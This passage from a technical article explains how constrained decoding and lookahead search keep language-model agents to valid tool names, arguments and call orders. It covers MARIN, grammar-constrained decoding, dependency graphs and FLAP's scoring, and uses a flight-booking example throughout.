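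All these models are small and old by current standards. The researchers expected constraints to help larger models less, since larger models make fewer of the errors that constraints prevent. The low rates of invented names in recent models support that expectation.

### Function calls in code

Coding models also invent APIs, meaning functions that code can call. In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues on code from Huawei, four models invented or misused 12.8% of calls to public libraries but 85.3% of calls to project-specific functions. Public libraries appear often in training data, unlike a company's internal functions.

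MARIN analyzes a Java project to find which functions are available where the model is about to write a call. It puts the relevant parts of the project in the prompt and builds a trie from the function names to mask tokens that don't fit any of them. A second mask makes the model close the brackets immediately if the function takes no arguments and leave them open if it takes some.

The paper's title describes MARIN as "dependency aware". The dependencies are the files that a piece of code imports, the functions it uses and the functions available to it. MARIN can establish that `willReact` exists for a certain object, but it has no rule that one function must run before another.

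Chen and colleagues tested six models on 416 incomplete functions from 98 recent Java projects. In the 221 cases where the missing call came early in the function, the average share of hallucinated calls fell from 70% to 17%. Most of this improvement came from the project information in the prompt, which alone reduced the share to about 29%. The masks accounted for the remaining 12 points. On 109 samples from Huawei's projects, the share fell from about 85% to 25% for two of the company's models.

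A working hard constraint should reduce the rate of invented names to zero. The paper's formula suggests one reason some remain. It multiplies each forbidden token's raw score by zero, whereas the usual method sets the score to minus infinity. Permitted tokens can have negative raw scores, so a forbidden token with a score of zero could still beat them. If the software follows the formula, the mask is not a hard constraint. Other errors may come from the limit of 15 tokens per call, which would cut off long names, or from gaps in the analysis of the project.

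### What the mask guarantees

When a mask works as intended, every completed call names a tool on the list, uses only that tool's argument names and gives each value in its declared form, such as a whole number or one of five listed cuisines. Some decoders, including FANTASE, also ensure that no required argument is missing. The model may still choose the wrong tool, call it too early or give an incorrect value in the right form.

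The guarantee depends on the list of allowed tools. Wang, Jean and colleagues compiled theirs from the functions in a training dataset, so their decoder would block any real function missing from that dataset. The guarantee also applies only after the program has recognized the start of a call. In text mode, the model can name any tool, and an agent that searches ordinary text for calls could try to run one that was generated without the mask.

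The last condition is that the masking software must be correct. This is hard because arguments can contain lists within lists, and a finite-state machine cannot track brackets nested to arbitrary depth. General-purpose decoders therefore use a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text, together with a parser that records which brackets are still open. In a grammar for sums, for example, the mask must exclude a closing bracket after `1` but permit it after `(1`.

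The parser reads units such as numbers and brackets, which do not line up with the model's tokens. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, identify this mismatch as the main source of complexity. Their algorithm, GreatGramma, builds a table in advance of the units that each token could produce at each point. For example, after `1`, the token `2` extends the number, while `+` ends it and begins a new unit. While the model writes, the parser determines which sequences of units are acceptable, and the algorithm uses the table to convert these into permitted tokens.

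Park and colleagues compared GreatGramma with existing decoders and found that some of these masked valid tokens and some never finished preparing simple grammars. XGrammar, a widely known decoder, failed to process one of the test grammars and crashed or ran endlessly on others. They tested versions from early 2025 or before, and developers may have fixed the faults since.

### A machine-checked decoder

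In November 2026, Bhat and colleagues, a group that includes two of GreatGramma's creators, released a proof in Lean that a version of the algorithm is correct. Let $w$ be the tokens written so far, $v$ a candidate for the next token and $L_G$ the set of texts that the grammar allows. The theorem states that, as long as $w$ can still lead to a valid text,

$$\text{the checker permits } v \iff \text{there is a } u \text{ such that } \mathrm{text}(wvu)\in L_G$$

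where $u$ is some sequence of further tokens and $\mathrm{text}$ converts tokens into characters. The checker also lets the model stop exactly when the text so far is complete and valid. Bhat and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for a complete grammar-constrained decoding algorithm.

The work uncovered an error in the published version of GreatGramma that could let the model stop in the middle of a unit. The paper's example is a rule that permits `a`, `aba`, `ababa` and so on. After `ab`, the original algorithm returned to its starting state, where stopping was allowed, even though `ab` is incomplete. The corrected version has a separate starting state that it never returns to partway through a unit.

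The theorem holds only if every character is available as its own token, no unit is empty, and the grammar has no dead ends. It also requires a whitespace character, such as a line break, that always ends the current unit and that the parser then ignores. This last assumption is the most restrictive. Bhat and colleagues proved that a simple form of JSON meets these conditions, with the line break as that character. Python and YAML (a format common in configuration files) may not, because their spacing carries meaning.

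The JSON example covers general syntax, not a specific set of tools. To extend the guarantee to an agent's tool calls, a developer would have to express the tools as a grammar, build the components that read it and prove that those components satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The verified program is also not ready for everyday use, because one of its searches takes exponential time. The theorem doesn't establish that the grammar matches the available tools, so if the grammar still includes a tool that the developer has removed, a correct checker will permit calls to it.

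## How can the order of calls be written as a constraint?

A program can work out which tools depend on which, keep a record of the calls already made, and mask the name of every tool whose prerequisites are missing. The model then cannot write a call that breaks the program's ordering rules. This needs only a small addition to the trie of tool names. Getting the rules right is harder, because tool descriptions leave out many dependencies and automatic methods for finding them often make mistakes.

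### Building a dependency graph

Roy and colleagues derive a dependency graph from the tools' inputs and outputs. In this graph, a tool that returns a value comes before any tool that needs that value. The table lists what each of the six flight-booking tools needs from other tools and what it returns.

| Tool | Needs | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| `GetAirports` | Nothing | Airport code |
| `FindFlight` | Airport code | Flight ID |
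| `Confirm` | Nothing | Confirmation status |
| `CreateTrip` | Flight ID, confirmation status | Trip ID |
| `GetPayInfo` | Nothing | Payment information |
| `OrderTrip` | Trip ID, payment information, confirmation status | Order status |

Drawing an arrow from each supplier to each tool that needs its output gives this graph:

```
GetAirports ──> FindFlight ──┐
                             ├──> CreateTrip ──┐
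Confirm ─────────────────────┘                 ├──> OrderTrip
GetPayInfo ────────────────────────────────────┘
```

The drawing omits an arrow from `Confirm` to `OrderTrip`, which adds nothing because `Confirm` already has to come before `CreateTrip`.

Without rules, an agent could make the six calls in 6! = 720 orders, but the graph allows only 15. `OrderTrip` depends directly or indirectly on all the others, so it must be last. `GetAirports`, `FindFlight` and `CreateTrip` must come in that order, and `Confirm` can go in any of the three positions before `CreateTrip`. `GetPayInfo` can then go in any of five positions around those four calls, which gives 3 × 5 = 15 orders.

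Some of the 15 orders make little sense. For example, the agent could take payment details and ask the user to confirm the trip before looking for a flight. The graph allows this because `Confirm` needs no input from another tool. The company's written workflow rules it out with three successive steps: suggest flights, confirm and create the trip, and order it. Each step has two calls whose order the graph already fixes, so only one order of all six calls satisfies both the graph and the workflow.

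| Rules | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| None | 720 |
| Inputs and outputs | 15 |
| Inputs and outputs, plus the workflow | 1 |

The workflow is written in ordinary language and names no tools, so a developer would have to assign tools to each step to turn it into a hard constraint. FLAP instead scores how closely the model's writing matches the steps, as described in the next section.

### The permitted set

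The permitted set contains the tools that the agent may call next. In FLAP, these are the tools that the agent has not yet called and whose prerequisites it has. If $A$ is the list of tools, $D$ is the set of tools already called and $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ is the set of tools with an arrow to $a$, then

$$\mathrm{Permitted}(D)=\{a\in A\setminus D : \mathrm{pre}(a)\subseteq D\}$$

After each call, the program adds the tool to $D$ and updates the permitted set. For the six flight-booking tools, the usual plan goes as follows:

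| Latest call | Permitted next |
|---|---|
| (none) | `GetAirports`, `Confirm`, `GetPayInfo` |
| `GetAirports` | `FindFlight`, `Confirm`, `GetPayInfo` |
| `FindFlight` | `Confirm`, `GetPayInfo` |
| `Confirm` | `CreateTrip`, `GetPayInfo` |
| `CreateTrip` | `GetPayInfo` |
| `GetPayInfo` | `OrderTrip` |

To avoid rechecking every tool after each call, the program can store the number of unmet prerequisites for each tool and subtract one whenever the agent completes one of them. A tool becomes permitted when its number reaches zero. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to generate practice tasks for agents.

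The same calculation shows which calls can run at the same time. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to run in parallel all calls with no unmet prerequisites, then run the calls that this unlocks. For example, the flight-booking agent could look up airports and collect payment details at the same time.

### Why the program tracks calls at run time

ToolDec builds its rules for names and arguments into a finite-state machine before the agent starts. Doing the same for order is usually impractical, because the machine needs a separate state for every possible set of completed calls. If $n$ calls are independent, the agent may have made any combination of them, which gives $2^n$ states.

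This number grows quickly even in small domains. Roy and colleagues' restaurant and ride domain has 22 tools, ten of which only ask the customer for information such as a city or a budget. These ten have no prerequisites, so they alone produce 1,024 states. Thirty such tools would produce more than a billion, and each state would need its own version of the name trie.

Dependencies rule out many sets of completed calls. In the flight example, only 15 of the 64 sets respect the graph (the match with the 15 orders is a coincidence). But it is much simpler to store whether each tool's call has completed and work out which calls are permitted when the agent is about to make one.

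### Masking names by order

To enforce the order, the program permits a token only if it continues the name of a tool in the permitted set. Suppose the agent has just called `GetAirports`. The trie below shows eight of the 13 tools in the trip domain, with simplified tokens:

```
start ─┬─ Find ───┬─ Flight       permitted
       │          ├─ Hotel        permitted
       │          └─ RentalCar    permitted
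       ├─ Get ────┬─ PayInfo      permitted
       │          └─ Airports     masked: already called
       ├─ Confirm                 permitted
       ├─ Create ─── Trip         masked: too early
       └─ Order ──── Trip         masked: too early
```

The program has to mask `Order` at the first token of the name. If it checked only complete names, the model could write `Order` and then have no permitted way to continue. The program allows `Get` because it can lead to `GetPayInfo`, but masks `Airports` at the next token.

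This makes the order a hard constraint. The model cannot write `OrderTrip` until it has called `CreateTrip` and `GetPayInfo`, but it can still choose the wrong tool from the five permitted.

Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, says it uses a simpler version. The names of its browser tools all begin with `browser_`, and those of its command-line tools begin with `shell_`. To restrict the agent to browser tools, the program writes the start of the call, up to and including `browser_`, and the model completes the name. This controls which group of tools the agent can use at a given point, but does not by itself impose an order within the group.

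A mask must also let the model call no tool. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of when models should decline to make a call, notes that a list restricted to tool names can remove this option. In the trip domain, for example, the `Finish` tool needs an order status, which only `OrderTrip` supplies. If calling `Finish` were the only way to end a plan, a strict decoder would force the agent to place an order before stopping, even if the user had changed their mind.

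### When the agent can get stuck

An agent always has a permitted call until it has called every tool if every rule only requires one tool to be called before another, the graph has no cycles, and every prerequisite is available. Starting from any uncalled tool, we can move to one of its unmet prerequisites, then to an unmet prerequisite of that tool, and so on. Because the graph has no cycles and the number of tools is finite, this must end at an uncalled tool with no unmet prerequisites, which the agent can call.

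A permitted call also never undoes another tool's prerequisites, so the agent can still make the right call after an unnecessary one. The program therefore does not need to look ahead.

This guarantee fails if the graph contains a cycle. Suppose one tool takes a customer ID and returns an order ID, while another takes an order ID and returns a customer ID. Matching inputs to outputs produces an arrow in each direction, so neither tool can come first. In practice, the user would probably supply one of the IDs. Zhou and colleagues break cycles by deleting arrows, starting with those that reflect a logical order rather than a required input. *AgentSkiller* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), another system for generating training data, has a language model redraw the graph if a program finds a cycle or a tool that cannot be reached from the start.

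Limits on the number of calls can also leave the agent stuck. Suppose it may make only six calls and must end by ordering a flight. Booking the flight requires all six, but `FindRentalCar` is also permitted at the start. If the agent calls it, only five calls remain, and the agent can't finish even if it follows every ordering rule from then on. To prevent this, the program must check before each call whether enough calls would remain afterward to finish. In this example, it can count `OrderTrip` and its unmet prerequisites.

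Rules that require a later call create a similar problem. If a company requires the agent to order or cancel every trip it creates, the program must stop the agent from ending the conversation until it has done so. But if the order can't go through and the list has no cancellation tool, the agent can't meet the requirement or end the conversation.

### What a simple graph leaves out

`CreateTrip` actually accepts a flight, hotel or car ID. The graph for the whole domain therefore has arrows to it from `FindFlight`, `FindHotel` and `FindRentalCar`. A program that treated all three as prerequisites would make the agent search for a hotel and a car whenever someone wanted only a flight. The correct condition is:

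`Confirm` **and** (`FindFlight` **or** `FindHotel` **or** `FindRentalCar`)

One solution is to label each arrow with the input it fills, as in *GOAT* (2025), a training method for agents. The program can then permit a tool once every required input has at least one source. The agent still cannot get stuck, as long as it can reach a source for each input.

The user can also supply inputs. Someone who asks for a flight from ORD has already given the airport code, so the agent doesn't need to call `GetAirports`. *ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to separate inputs that a person would naturally provide, such as a city, from those that normally come from another tool, such as a hotel ID.

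FLAP's permitted set excludes tools that the agent has already called, but comparing flights on two dates may require two calls to `FindFlight`. If repeats were simply allowed, `Confirm` would still count as complete after the user had confirmed one trip, and the agent could create a second trip without asking again. Yue and colleagues avoid this by making each call, rather than each tool, a separate node in the graph, so the second `CreateTrip` can have its own `Confirm`.

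A simple graph also assumes that every call succeeds. If `FindFlight` returns an error and the program still marks it as complete, `CreateTrip` becomes available without a flight to book. FLAP's experiments avoid this problem because the model writes the whole plan before any tool runs. An agent that runs tools as it plans should record a call as complete only after it succeeds. Some rules also depend on what the call returned, which a later section covers.

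### Where the arrows come from

#### Tool descriptions

Matching inputs to outputs is easy if the tool descriptions are complete and use consistent names. Roy and colleagues wrote their own descriptions, so a flight ID has the same name wherever it appears. Real documentation is often less helpful. For example, the tool descriptions in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, don't list outputs.

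Even perfect descriptions of tools' inputs and outputs can omit important rules. In Roy and colleagues' restaurant and ride domain, `Authenticate` checks the customer's identity and returns only true or false. `CancelRide` needs a ride ID and a refund method, neither of which comes from `Authenticate`. A graph based on inputs and outputs would therefore let the agent cancel a ride without checking who was asking, even though the written workflow requires that check.

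The graph also can't show when to call tools that have no inputs or outputs. Xu, Wang and colleagues give the example of `delete_all_notes`, which would have no arrows, so a decoder following the graph would allow it at any time. They have a language model review the graph to add missing arrows and remove false ones.

#### Developers

A developer can add the missing rules by hand, but this is slow for a large set of tools. For *In-N-Out* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2025), two experienced software developers labeled connections between the inputs and outputs of 550 tools. Automatic filters reduced about 2.2 million possible pairs to 51,823. The developers initially disagreed on about a fifth of those and settled the differences through discussion.

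The labels record whether one tool *can* supply an input to another, not whether it *must* come first. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of nine apps that supplied most of the tools, each tool had an average of 32 possible suppliers, so a program that treated them all as prerequisites would block almost every call.

Order rules can also come from the user. In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, a language model finds phrases such as "call X first, then Y" in requests and converts them into ordered lists of tools.

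#### Language models

Language models can infer arrows from documentation, but they make many errors. Lee and colleagues asked models to label each pair as connected reliably, connected only in some cases, or not connected. GPT-4.1 was right 70.0% of the time on a set of public web services and 47.7% on AppWorld, where guessing would score 33%. The test used only pairs that had passed the filters, so it left out the easy cases. GPT-4.1 was released in 2025, and current models would probably do better.

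Extra training helped, but the types of error depended on the tools. A Qwen model trained on the web services missed 46% of the reliable connections between different apps in AppWorld. When Lee and colleagues trained it on AppWorld and tested it on the web services, it instead labeled 48% of the unconnected pairs within the same subject area as reliable connections.

Yue and colleagues applied this approach to 50,011 tools. Three language models voted on each pair, and a fourth broke ties. The resulting graph had 147,503 arrows, and the models considered 43,087 (29%) of them mandatory. The rest showed a common or useful order that was not required. In 5,258 pairs, the arrows ran in both directions. If both arrows in such a pair were mandatory, a strict decoder could never permit either tool.

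*GOAT* adds a test in which a language model runs one tool and checks whether its output can fill the other tool's input. Lee and colleagues caution that some tools can no longer be run, and that a call can succeed even when the connection between the tools makes no sense.

### What happens when an arrow is wrong

A missing arrow lets the agent make a call too early, as with `CancelRide`. A false arrow makes it complete an unnecessary call first, or blocks a tool permanently if the supposed prerequisite is unavailable. Under a hard constraint, the model cannot ignore a false arrow, just as it cannot call a tool missing from the list.

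Zhou and colleagues argue that wrong arrows do little harm in ToolVerse, because the tasks, the correct answers and the checks all come from the same graph. That argument doesn't apply to a decoder, because its users' requests don't come from the graph.

It therefore makes sense to mask only on arrows that a developer has reviewed and considers mandatory. In AgentSkiller, Sun and colleagues similarly treat a required login as a hard constraint, but a typical habit, such as viewing an item before adding it to a cart, as a soft one.

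Less certain arrows can still be useful as advice. Lee and colleagues used a trained model to predict the prerequisites of the τ-bench tools, then added them to the tool descriptions but did not use a mask. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50% to 60% on 50 airline tasks, and from 60.9% to 62.6% on 115 retail tasks. In one airline task, the agent originally entered the flight's departure date as a passenger's date of birth. With the new description, it looked up the passenger's details first and used the correct date.

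## How does lookahead search choose the next call in a plan?

Lookahead search takes several possible next tokens, has the model continue the text from each one, and chooses a token based on those continuations. In FLAP, the planning method of Roy and colleagues, each continuation runs to the end of the next tool call. A program scores it on whether that call is permitted and on how well the model's reasoning fits the workflow and the user's request. The score usually outweighs the probability the model assigns to the token, but the search can still choose an out-of-order call.

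### What masks miss

FLAP's prompt tells the model to write a short explanation, or thought, before each call, such as "Now I can suggest flights" before a call to `FindFlight`. The thoughts connect the calls to the company's written workflow, which names no tools. A program can compare the meaning of "Now I can suggest flights" with the workflow step "Suggest flights to the customer". The tool name `GetAirports` has much less in common with that step, even though the step requires calling that tool.

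A token mask doesn't help with thoughts, because there is no list of permitted sentences. It also acts too late. Suppose the agent has just looked up the airports and writes "Now I can order the trip". A mask can block the call to `OrderTrip`, but only when the model starts writing the tool's name. By then the thought is part of the plan, and the model has to follow it with a call that doesn't match it.

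It would be better to steer the model away from "order" before it writes the word. But "order" is a valid word, and you can't tell from the text so far which call will come next. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mask checks only whether the text so far is valid, not what it will lead to.

### From route finding to text

A\* (pronounced "A star"), a search method from 1968, deals with the same problem in route finding. For each place $n$ it could explore next, it adds the distance already traveled, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the distance left, $h(n)$:

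$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

A\* next explores the place with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Suppose one road has taken us 10 km with an estimated 50 km to go, and another has taken us 20 km with an estimated 30 km to go. We have travelled less far on the first road, but A\* continues along the second because its estimated total is 50 km instead of 60 km.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021) adapted this idea to language models in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*. A partial text takes the place of a location on the map, and adding a token takes the place of a move. The decoder looks for the highest score rather than the shortest distance:

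$$f(y_{\le t})=\log P(y_{\le t})+\max_{\text{continuations}}h(y_{\le t+\ell})$$

The first term is the log probability of the text up to and including the candidate token $y_t$. For the second term, the model generates one or more trial continuations of $\ell$ tokens, and the program uses them to estimate how well the finished text will satisfy the constraints. Without the second term, the method is ordinary beam search.

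One of the tasks was to write a sentence containing certain words. In one example, the sentence had to contain "snow". The model gave "summer" a higher probability than "winter" as the next word, but "snow" was much more likely to appear later after "winter", so the decoder chose "winter".

The method is only "A\*esque" because it permanently drops low-scoring partial texts, as beam search does. A\* keeps every unexplored option and can return to it. It always finds the shortest route if its estimates never exceed the true remaining distance. The text version has no such guarantee.

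In Lu and colleagues' tests, performance peaked when the search looked five to seven tokens ahead and declined beyond that, probably because longer trial continuations are less reliable predictions. Trying one continuation per candidate with greedy decoding was the fastest option and worked about as well as trying several.

Looking ahead helps much more than keeping more candidate texts. In *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a sentence using each of 1,000 sets of words. OPT-13B, an older open-weight model, used every required word in 60.8% of cases with greedy decoding, 63.7% with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts, and 93.1% with lookahead.

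*DeAL*, by Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), extended the method to any property that a program or another model can score. Many such properties are hard to judge from unfinished text. For instance, nobody can tell from the first four words of a summary whether it will stay within a ten-word limit. A trial continuation gives the scorer a more complete text to judge.

### How FLAP chooses a token

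FLAP applies lookahead to plans of tool calls. It works as follows:

1. The prompt contains the tool descriptions, the workflows and the user's request. It also includes two opening steps that show the model the format of a thought and a call.
2. A program builds one dependency graph for the tools and another for the workflow steps, and records which of them the plan has already covered.
3. The program takes the ten most probable next tokens ($k=10$).
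4. From each of these tokens, the model writes on until it has completed one thought and one call, up to a limit of 32 tokens ($L=32$).
5. The program scores each thought and call as a whole, including any part that was already in the plan.
6. It combines this score with the token's probability, adds the winning token to the plan and discards the trial text. It then returns to step 3 for the next token.

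The plan ends when the model writes a call to `Finish`. No tool runs during planning, so a trial continuation that contains `OrderTrip` doesn't order anything.

FLAP is closer to greedy decoding with lookahead than to beam search, because the decoder keeps only one of the ten tokens at each step. Roy and colleagues nevertheless call $k$ the beam size.

#### The four parts of the score

The score for a trial continuation has four parts, each with a maximum of 1:

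| Part | What the program compares |
|---|---|
| $H_{\text{step}}$ | The thought with the permitted workflow steps |
| $H_{\text{call}}$ | The call with the permitted set of tools |
| $H_{\text{request}}$ | The thought with the user's request |
| $H_{\text{match}}$ | The thought with the description of the tool in the call |

The comparisons use a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to rate how similar two texts are in meaning. We write this rating as $\mathrm{sim}$.

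For $H_{\text{step}}$, the program first finds the workflow step $\hat s$ that is most similar to the thought. A step is permitted if the plan has completed the steps before it, or if the step is already in progress. The score is then

$$H_{\text{step}}=\begin{cases}\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sim}(\text{thought},\hat s) & \text{if } \hat s \text{ is permitted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 1 if $\hat s$ is the same step that the previous thought matched, 0.5 if it is a different step in the same workflow, and 0.1 if it belongs to another workflow. The weight of 1 encourages the model to finish a step that needs several calls, such as suggesting flights, which requires both `GetAirports` and `FindFlight`. The weight of 0.1 discourages it from switching to another task, such as booking a car. These weights suit the test requests, which each had a single purpose, but a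 request for both a flight and a car would need different weights.

For $H_{\text{call}}$, the program finds the tool name $\hat a$ in the list that is most similar to the name $a$ in the call:

$$H_{\text{call}}=\beta\cdot\mathrm{sim}(a,\hat a)$$

The weight $\beta$ is 1 for a permitted tool, 0 for a tool that the plan has already called, and 0.1 for a tool that is not yet permitted or does not exist. A real tool's name is most similar to itself, with a similarity of 1, so the tool's score is $\beta$.

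$H_{\text{request}}$ and $H_{\text{match}}$ are similarity ratings with no extra weights. $H_{\text{request}}$ keeps the plan on the user's subject, and $H_{\text{match}}$ discourages calls that don't fit the thoughts before them. When Roy and colleagues left out $H_{\text{match}}$, one model wrote that it had suggested flights and then called `GetPayInfo`.

#### The format check and the final score

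The program adds the four parts with equal weight, then checks whether the continuation has the required format:

$$H=\begin{cases}H_{\text{step}}+H_{\text{call}}+H_{\text{request}}+H_{\text{match}} & \text{if the format is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The 32-token limit probably favors short thoughts under this check. If a thought is so long that the trial text ends before the call, the format is incomplete and the score should be zero.

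The final score for a candidate token $y$ is a weighted sum of its probability $P$, given the text so far, and the score $H$ of its continuation:

$$S(y)=(1-\lambda)\,P(y)+\lambda\,H(y)$$

Roy and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.7, so the score is $0.3P+0.7H$.

### A worked example

Suppose a user wants to fly from New York to Chicago. The agent has called `GetAirports`, and its next thought begins "Now, I can". The table shows four of the ten candidate tokens. The continuations come from an example by Roy and colleagues, but all the numbers are invented.

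| Next token | Trial continuation | $P$ | $H_{\text{step}}$ | $H_{\text{call}}$ | $H_{\text{request}}$ | $H_{\text{match}}$ | $H$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `order` | order the trip → `OrderTrip` | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| `suggest` | suggest flights → `FindFlight` | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3.10 | 2.23 |
| `find` | find a rental car → `FindRentalCar` | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 1.54 |
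| `create` | create the trip using `Create` | 0.10 | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0.03 |

Greedy decoding would choose `order`, the most probable token, and the plan would probably then call `OrderTrip` too early. The thought matches a workflow step that is not yet permitted, so $H_{\text{step}}$ is 0. `OrderTrip` is not in the permitted set either, so $H_{\text{call}}$ is 0.10. The final score is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 1.15 = 0.96.

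The token `suggest` is less than half as probable, but it leads to a permitted call and continues the step the agent has already begun. Its score is 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 3.10 = 2.23, so FLAP chooses it. The agent avoids the early call about a dozen tokens before a mask would have blocked it, and its thought will match its call.

`FindRentalCar` comes second because it is a permitted call, though wrong for this request. FLAP scores it below `FindFlight` because its thought belongs to the car workflow and has little to do with the request. The last continuation scores zero because it lacks the marker that should introduce a call, so the program doesn't need to compute the four parts.

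FLAP adds only the word `suggest` to the plan. For the next token, it takes ten new candidates and writes a new continuation for each, so the call in the plan may still differ from the one in the trial text.

### Why the score usually outweighs the model

A probability cannot exceed 1, but $H$ can reach 4 if the thought continues the previous step, or 3.5 if it moves to a new step in the same workflow. With $\lambda$ at 0.7, the probability adds at most 0.3 to the final score, while $H$ can add up to 2.8. In practice $H$ will be lower, since a thought is rarely identical to the request or the tool description, but a lead of 0.43 in $H$ still outweighs any difference in probability. In the example, `order` would score lower than `suggest` even if the model gave it a probability of 0.99.

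This calculation assumes $P$ is a probability. Roy and colleagues define it that way but also call it the model's logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Logits can be much larger than 1, so the model's preference would count for more if the software used them.

Lu et al. and Huang et al. use log probabilities, which penalize unlikely tokens much more heavily than FLAP does. A token with a probability of 0.001 has a log probability of about −6.9, which the constraint score has to offset. In FLAP, the same token scores only 0.3 lower than one the model considers certain, so the limit of ten candidates is the main protection against strange word choices.

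The value of $\lambda$ also determines how strictly FLAP enforces the order of calls. If two candidates are otherwise equal, a permitted call scores 0.9 more on $H_{\text{call}}$ than an early one. This always outweighs the difference in probability if $0.9\lambda>1-\lambda$, that is, if $\lambda$ is above about 0.53.

The tuning results fit this threshold. Roy and colleagues tried different values with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on five requests for each of their 13 tasks:

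| $\lambda$ | Average share of calls out of order |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 31.3% |
| 0.3 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.0% |

The biggest drop came between 0.5 and 0.7. The highest value tested was 0.7, so the best value could be higher. The number of candidates mattered less. With 5, 10 and 15 candidates, the shares were 4.4%, 3.0% and 4.1%, small differences given how much the results varied between plans.

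### Why out-of-order calls remain possible

#### The constraint is soft

An early call still receives 0.1 for $H_{\text{call}}$, and high scores on the other three parts can raise its total above that of a permitted call. Suppose the model writes a thought about suggesting flights but then calls `CreateTrip`. The thought fits a permitted step and the request, so this continuation might score 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 2.20, more than the 2.13 for the permitted call to `FindRentalCar` in the worked example.

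Roy and colleagues say that setting $\beta$ to zero would turn this into a hard constraint. But the program adds the four parts together, so a zero for one of them doesn't exclude a call. In this example, $H$ would fall only to 2.10. FLAP already gives repeated calls a zero for $H_{\text{call}}$, and some of its plans still contain them.

The format check is stricter because it sets all of $H$ to zero, but it is not a hard constraint either. If all ten continuations fail it, the search picks the most probable token.

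A developer who needs a guarantee could use lookahead to guide the thoughts and a mask to restrict the tool names. Roy and colleagues did not test this combination.

#### The model has to propose the right call

FLAP can choose only among the ten continuations the model generates. If none of them leads to `FindFlight`, the decoder picks the best one anyway, even if it is poor. A mask keeps every tool name in the list available, including those to which the model assigns very low probability.

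The prompt can still matter when lookahead is used. Huang and colleagues had Falcon-7B summarize news articles with a limit of ten words. The model met the limit in 16% of cases when only the prompt mentioned it, 44% when only the lookahead score enforced it, and 73% with both. MPT-7B, though, reached 53% with lookahead whether or not the prompt mentioned the limit.

#### Similar wording can be misleading

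A thought can resemble a workflow step without meaning the same thing. "I should not order the trip yet" is a sensible thought after `GetAirports`, but the similarity model would probably match it to the step for ordering the trip and give it an $H_{\text{step}}$ of zero. Similarity also can't represent conditions, such as offering a refund only if the customer canceled within a day.

*COVENANT* (2026) instead translates the written workflow into a formal structure with ordered steps, branches and requirements. It then uses a controller to guide the agent through that structure and checks the agent's actions as they happen. This avoids judging resemblance at every token, but it depends on the workflow being translated correctly.

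### Other ways to score a continuation

FLAP's formula is written by hand, and a developer may have to adjust its weights for a new model or set of tasks. *Predictive-Decoding*, a method from *Non-myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (2024), needs no task-specific formula. It samples several possible continuations and chooses what to write mainly by using the model's own evaluation of them. It is therefore easier to apply to new tasks, but it doesn't account for which calls are permitted unless a developer adds a score for that.

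A trained model can also do the scoring. In *ToolPRM*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) used about 5 million labeled steps to train a 3-billion-parameter model to score each decision within a call: the tool's name, each argument with its value, and whether the call is complete. The model classified 99.1% of test steps correctly. A scorer that approved every step would have been right about 86% of the time, because that share of the test steps was correct.

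Lin and colleagues use this scorer in a true beam search and recommend trying many continuations but keeping few. A model can notice an early mistake in a mathematical argument and correct it later, but a wrong tool name in a JSON call spoils everything that follows, so continuing from one is wasteful.

The program can also look ahead without generating the future text. SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, labeled by whether the finished text was valid. A small model then uses the parser's state to predict how likely each permitted token is to lead to valid text, and the decoder adjusts the token's probability accordingly. This corrects most of the distortion from masking one step at a time. However, SHIM predicts only whether the text will be valid under the grammar, so it couldn't replace FLAP's comparisons with the workflow and the request.

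### Looking beyond the next call

FLAP looks ahead only as far as the next call. This is enough for simple ordering rules, because under these rules a permitted call never makes a later one impossible. But it may not be enough to choose the best of several permitted calls, since an attractive first call can lead to a poor plan.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by moving through a network of facts. Beam search often committed too early to a poor path because it judged each step by how good it looked at the time. A short lookahead reduced these mistakes, but the benefit soon leveled off. A method that carried the results of complete paths back to the first decision did better.

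#### A search over whole calls

*ToolChain*, by Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2023), applies A\* to whole calls instead of tokens. The program keeps a tree of partial plans. It selects the plan with the lowest estimated total cost, asks the model for several possible next calls, and adds each extended plan to the tree. If the current plan's estimated cost rises above that of an earlier alternative, the program can return to that alternative. FLAP can't do this because it never removes a token that it has written.

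The cost so far depends on how closely the plan resembles past successful plans and how often the model generates the same call across repeated samples. To estimate the remaining cost, the program uses the latest call's usual position in past plans. It also has the model generate the rest of the plan, then calculates how much of the whole plan is already complete. With GPT-4, the method solved an average of 74.7% of tasks across four sets of tools, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4 without search.

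This approach needs a collection of successful plans, whereas FLAP needs only the tool descriptions and the workflow. It is also easier to use in planning than during execution, because an agent can abandon a branch of the search tree but can't always undo a call it has executed, such as a payment.

#### Values from the dependency graph

*ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026), a November paper from researchers at Amazon and Princeton, uses the dependency graph itself to look several calls ahead. The program picks a goal tool that would satisfy the request, such as `OrderTrip`, and calculates how useful each possible next call is for reaching it:

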